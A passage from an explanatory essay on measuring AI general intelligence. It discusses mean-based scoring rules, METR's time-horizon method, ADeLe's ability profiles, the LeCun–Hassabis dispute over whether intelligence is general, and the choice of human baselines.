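|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57% | 0% | 23% |
| GPT-5, but with 3 out of 10 for memory storage | 60% | 54% | 54% |
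| 4 out of 10 in every domain | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Full marks in nine domains, none in the tenth | 90% | 0% | 38% |

Under the first rule, GPT-5 ranks above the system that scores 4 out of 10 in everything, but under the other two it ranks below. The scores are the same each time, so the order depends entirely on the rule.

Fourati argues for a stricter rule on the grounds that abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory, for example, and lasting learning needs long-term memory, so the weakest part can limit the whole system. This is plausible for an AI system that has to manage a project for months. But his measure also implies that a system with full marks in nine domains is slightly less intelligent than one with 4 out of 10 in everything, which is less plausible. A deaf adult who scored zero for auditory processing would also have a geometric mean of zero, whatever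 else they could do.

The formula is also undefined when p is negative and a score is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with 0.0001%. Using 1% instead would raise GPT-5's result from 23% to about 36%, although no practical memory test could distinguish 0.0001% from 1%.

Scores under strict rules also depend on how finely someone divides the abilities, because almost everyone would score zero on at least one ability if the list were long enough. When Fourati applied an unweighted geometric mean to the smaller abilities within on-the-spot reasoning, GPT-5's score for that domain fell from 70% to 5% because it scored zero on adaptation.

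Fourati supports his measure by noting that GPT-5's score of 24% on it is close to the model's scores on ARC-AGI-2, which were 10% to 18% depending on the version. This is weak evidence, because a benchmark score depends on how hard the benchmark's designers made the questions. Fourati accepts that no single number can fully capture general intelligence and recommends reporting the arithmetic mean as well as his measure.

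### Time horizons

One can arrange tasks from easy to hard and find out how far a system gets, instead of averaging its scores. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, orders tasks by how long they take skilled people. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

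1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and bases each task's length on the times of those who succeed.
2. It runs the model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks.
3. It fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task.
4. It reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

For example, a model might have an 80% chance of completing a 30-minute task, a 50% chance for a two-hour task and a 20% chance for an eight-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is 30 minutes, and its 50% time horizon is two hours. These figures are how long the tasks take people. Models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete.

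*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a larger set of tasks. The new estimates were 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 for GPT-5 and 320 for Claude Opus 4.5. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

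This scale has advantages over an IQ score because minutes have a true zero and a model's horizon does not depend on how other models perform. However, the horizon does depend on the tasks used to measure it. METR had earlier put GPT-5's horizon at about 137 minutes. Since the model was the same, most of the difference from the later estimate of 214 minutes presumably comes from the new task set.

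A task's length also leaves much of a model's success or failure unexplained. METR looked at tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its earlier estimate of GPT-5's horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR warns against reading the horizon as a measure of general ability. The tasks mostly involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Models do worse on messier tasks. The people METR timed were also new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee could do in two hours. Someone who knew the project might need much less time.

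METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other areas, including self-driving and computer use, with less reliable data. Time horizons grew exponentially in those areas too, but their lengths differed. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If a model's horizon were ten hours for software and six minutes for another kind of work, a single average would be of little use in either field.

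The horizon is also better for comparing models with one another than for comparing a model with a person. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people, but does not calculate a horizon for those people, which would require counting their failed attempts as well.

### Matching a task's demands to a system's abilities

The ADeLe Team thinks a single dimension such as task length can explain and predict only a limited amount. Its method, also called ADeLe, uses 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, five cover areas of knowledge, and the last two cover how unusual a task is and how long it would take a person.

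Zhou and colleagues described each level of each scale, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more for very high demand. A story in which the reader has to work out what someone falsely believes might be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for reasoning about quantities. GPT-4o then rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale. On a sample of the questions, its ratings agreed well with those of five people.

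A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success when none of the other demands is higher. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural sciences and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If the testers had added many copies of the hardest questions, that percentage would have dropped below 40%, but the ability score would still have been 4.3.

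Zhou and colleagues give an example with four abilities. A system has levels 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0 of the same abilities. We should expect the system to fail, because the task demands level 4 of the second ability and the system has only level 2. Comparing averages would have misled us, since the system's average level of 2.25 is higher than the task's average demand of 1.25.

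The method also helps explain why researchers disagree about whether LLMs can reason. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, the same model can score above 90% on a reasoning test with low demands and below 15% on one with high demands. Both results are compatible with a model that can reason up to a certain level.

Microsoft says ADeLe's predictions are about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o. That figure seems to come from a measure other than accuracy, for which the ADeLe Team reports 0.88 for GPT-4o. It is the chance that, between a randomly chosen question the model got right and one it got wrong, ADeLe had rated success as more likely on the one it got right. Guessing would score 0.5. On kinds of task ADeLe had not seen before, GPT-4o's figure was 0.85 and the lowest of the 15 models' figures was 0.73, so the predictions are useful but far from certain.

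These results come from text questions and models no newer than early 2025, and the ADeLe Team acknowledges that AI has advanced a lot since then. All 15 profiles describe LLMs, so comparing a model with a person would require testing people on the same questions.

Even then, profiles would not always rank a human against a machine, because each may be ahead on some scales. Which one is better then depends on the task, and knowing that for one task may be enough for an employer filling a particular job.

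### Whether anything is general

Some AI researchers think a scale of general intelligence is a mistake. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said in December 2025 that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that people seem general to themselves only because they can't see the problems they are unable to solve. He pointed out that computers beat people at chess, calculators beat them at arithmetic, and many animals do some tasks better than people do (Fast Company, 2025).

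The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some extent. But he regards the brain as an approximation of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory, so in principle it could learn anything computable. He thinks LeCun confuses this kind of generality with universal intelligence, which would mean being good at everything.

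Two months later, LeCun and three colleagues answered in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that what a brain could do with unlimited time and memory is irrelevant, because real people have limited memory, time and attention and so can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

A short calculation supports them. A panel with 50 switches has about 10¹⁵ settings, so a rule that assigns "yes" or "no" to each setting without any pattern takes about 10¹⁵ bits to store. That is ten times Choi's estimate for a whole human brain, so nobody could learn most such rules.

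But the same limit applies to any computer with a finite memory, and nobody has a use for a rule without a pattern. Nothing can learn everything, but people can clearly learn an unusually wide range of useful things, and Goldfeder and colleagues themselves call our ability to adapt "incredible". Much of the dispute is therefore about which of these two abilities "general" should mean.

The two sides also draw different conclusions from chess. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that even Magnus Carlsen, often regarded as the best human player ever, is good at chess only by human standards. Hassabis is more impressed that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, as well as science and the Boeing 747. Both observations can be correct, since losing to a computer shows a lack of depth at one game, while inventing all these things is evidence of breadth.

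The disagreement between Hassabis and LeCun has little to do with how good current AI is. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Hassabis considered AI systems "nowhere near" human-level AGI, and that LeCun also doubted that LLMs would lead to human-level intelligence.

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system with this kind of intelligence could learn to exceed people at anything important they can do, and could also do useful things they can't. They would measure progress by how quickly a system adapts to new tasks. They expect specialised systems to outperform general ones, because a system that uses its limited capacity for one task should do that task better than one that divides it among many.

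This has the advantage of not treating human abilities as the limit. It also fits cases such as chess, where a specialised program is enough. But someone still has to decide which tasks are important, and a system may adapt quickly to some of them and slowly to others. A single measure of adaptability would therefore again require a rule for averaging those speeds.

### Which people to compare with

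"More intelligent than a human" could refer to an average adult, a specialist or all of humanity. Suppose a model scores 70 out of 100 in each of three fields, with these invented scores for people:

| | Law | Medicine | Accounting | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Average adult | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Lawyer | 85 | 20 | 20 | 42 |
| A specialist for each field | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 |

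The model scores higher than the average adult in every field. It also has a higher average score than the lawyer, but a client with a legal problem should still prefer the lawyer. A team with one specialist in each field outscores the model in all of them.

Todd thinks beating randomly chosen people is not very interesting, because employers hire people who specialise in the job. Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, which he describes, therefore compares AI with skilled people. A "competent" AGI matches the 50th percentile of skilled people over a wide range of non-physical tasks, an "expert" one matches the 90th, and a superintelligent one outperforms everyone. Its 2025 update still placed the leading systems below "competent". Hendrycks and colleagues instead compare AI with one well-educated adult. This standard is easier to meet in specialist fields, but it includes abilities that an employer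 might take for granted, such as storing memories.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* examines the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It concludes that evidence from 2024 and 2025 supports the claim if AGI is defined by task performance, but not if it is defined by human test batteries or by learning new skills. The economic definition would also require evidence that AI was replacing workers. One author did all the scoring, so others might reach different verdicts.

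No single person could have invented both chess and the 747. If we credit "human intelligence" with both, we should compare it with what many AI systems can achieve together, not with one model in one conversation.
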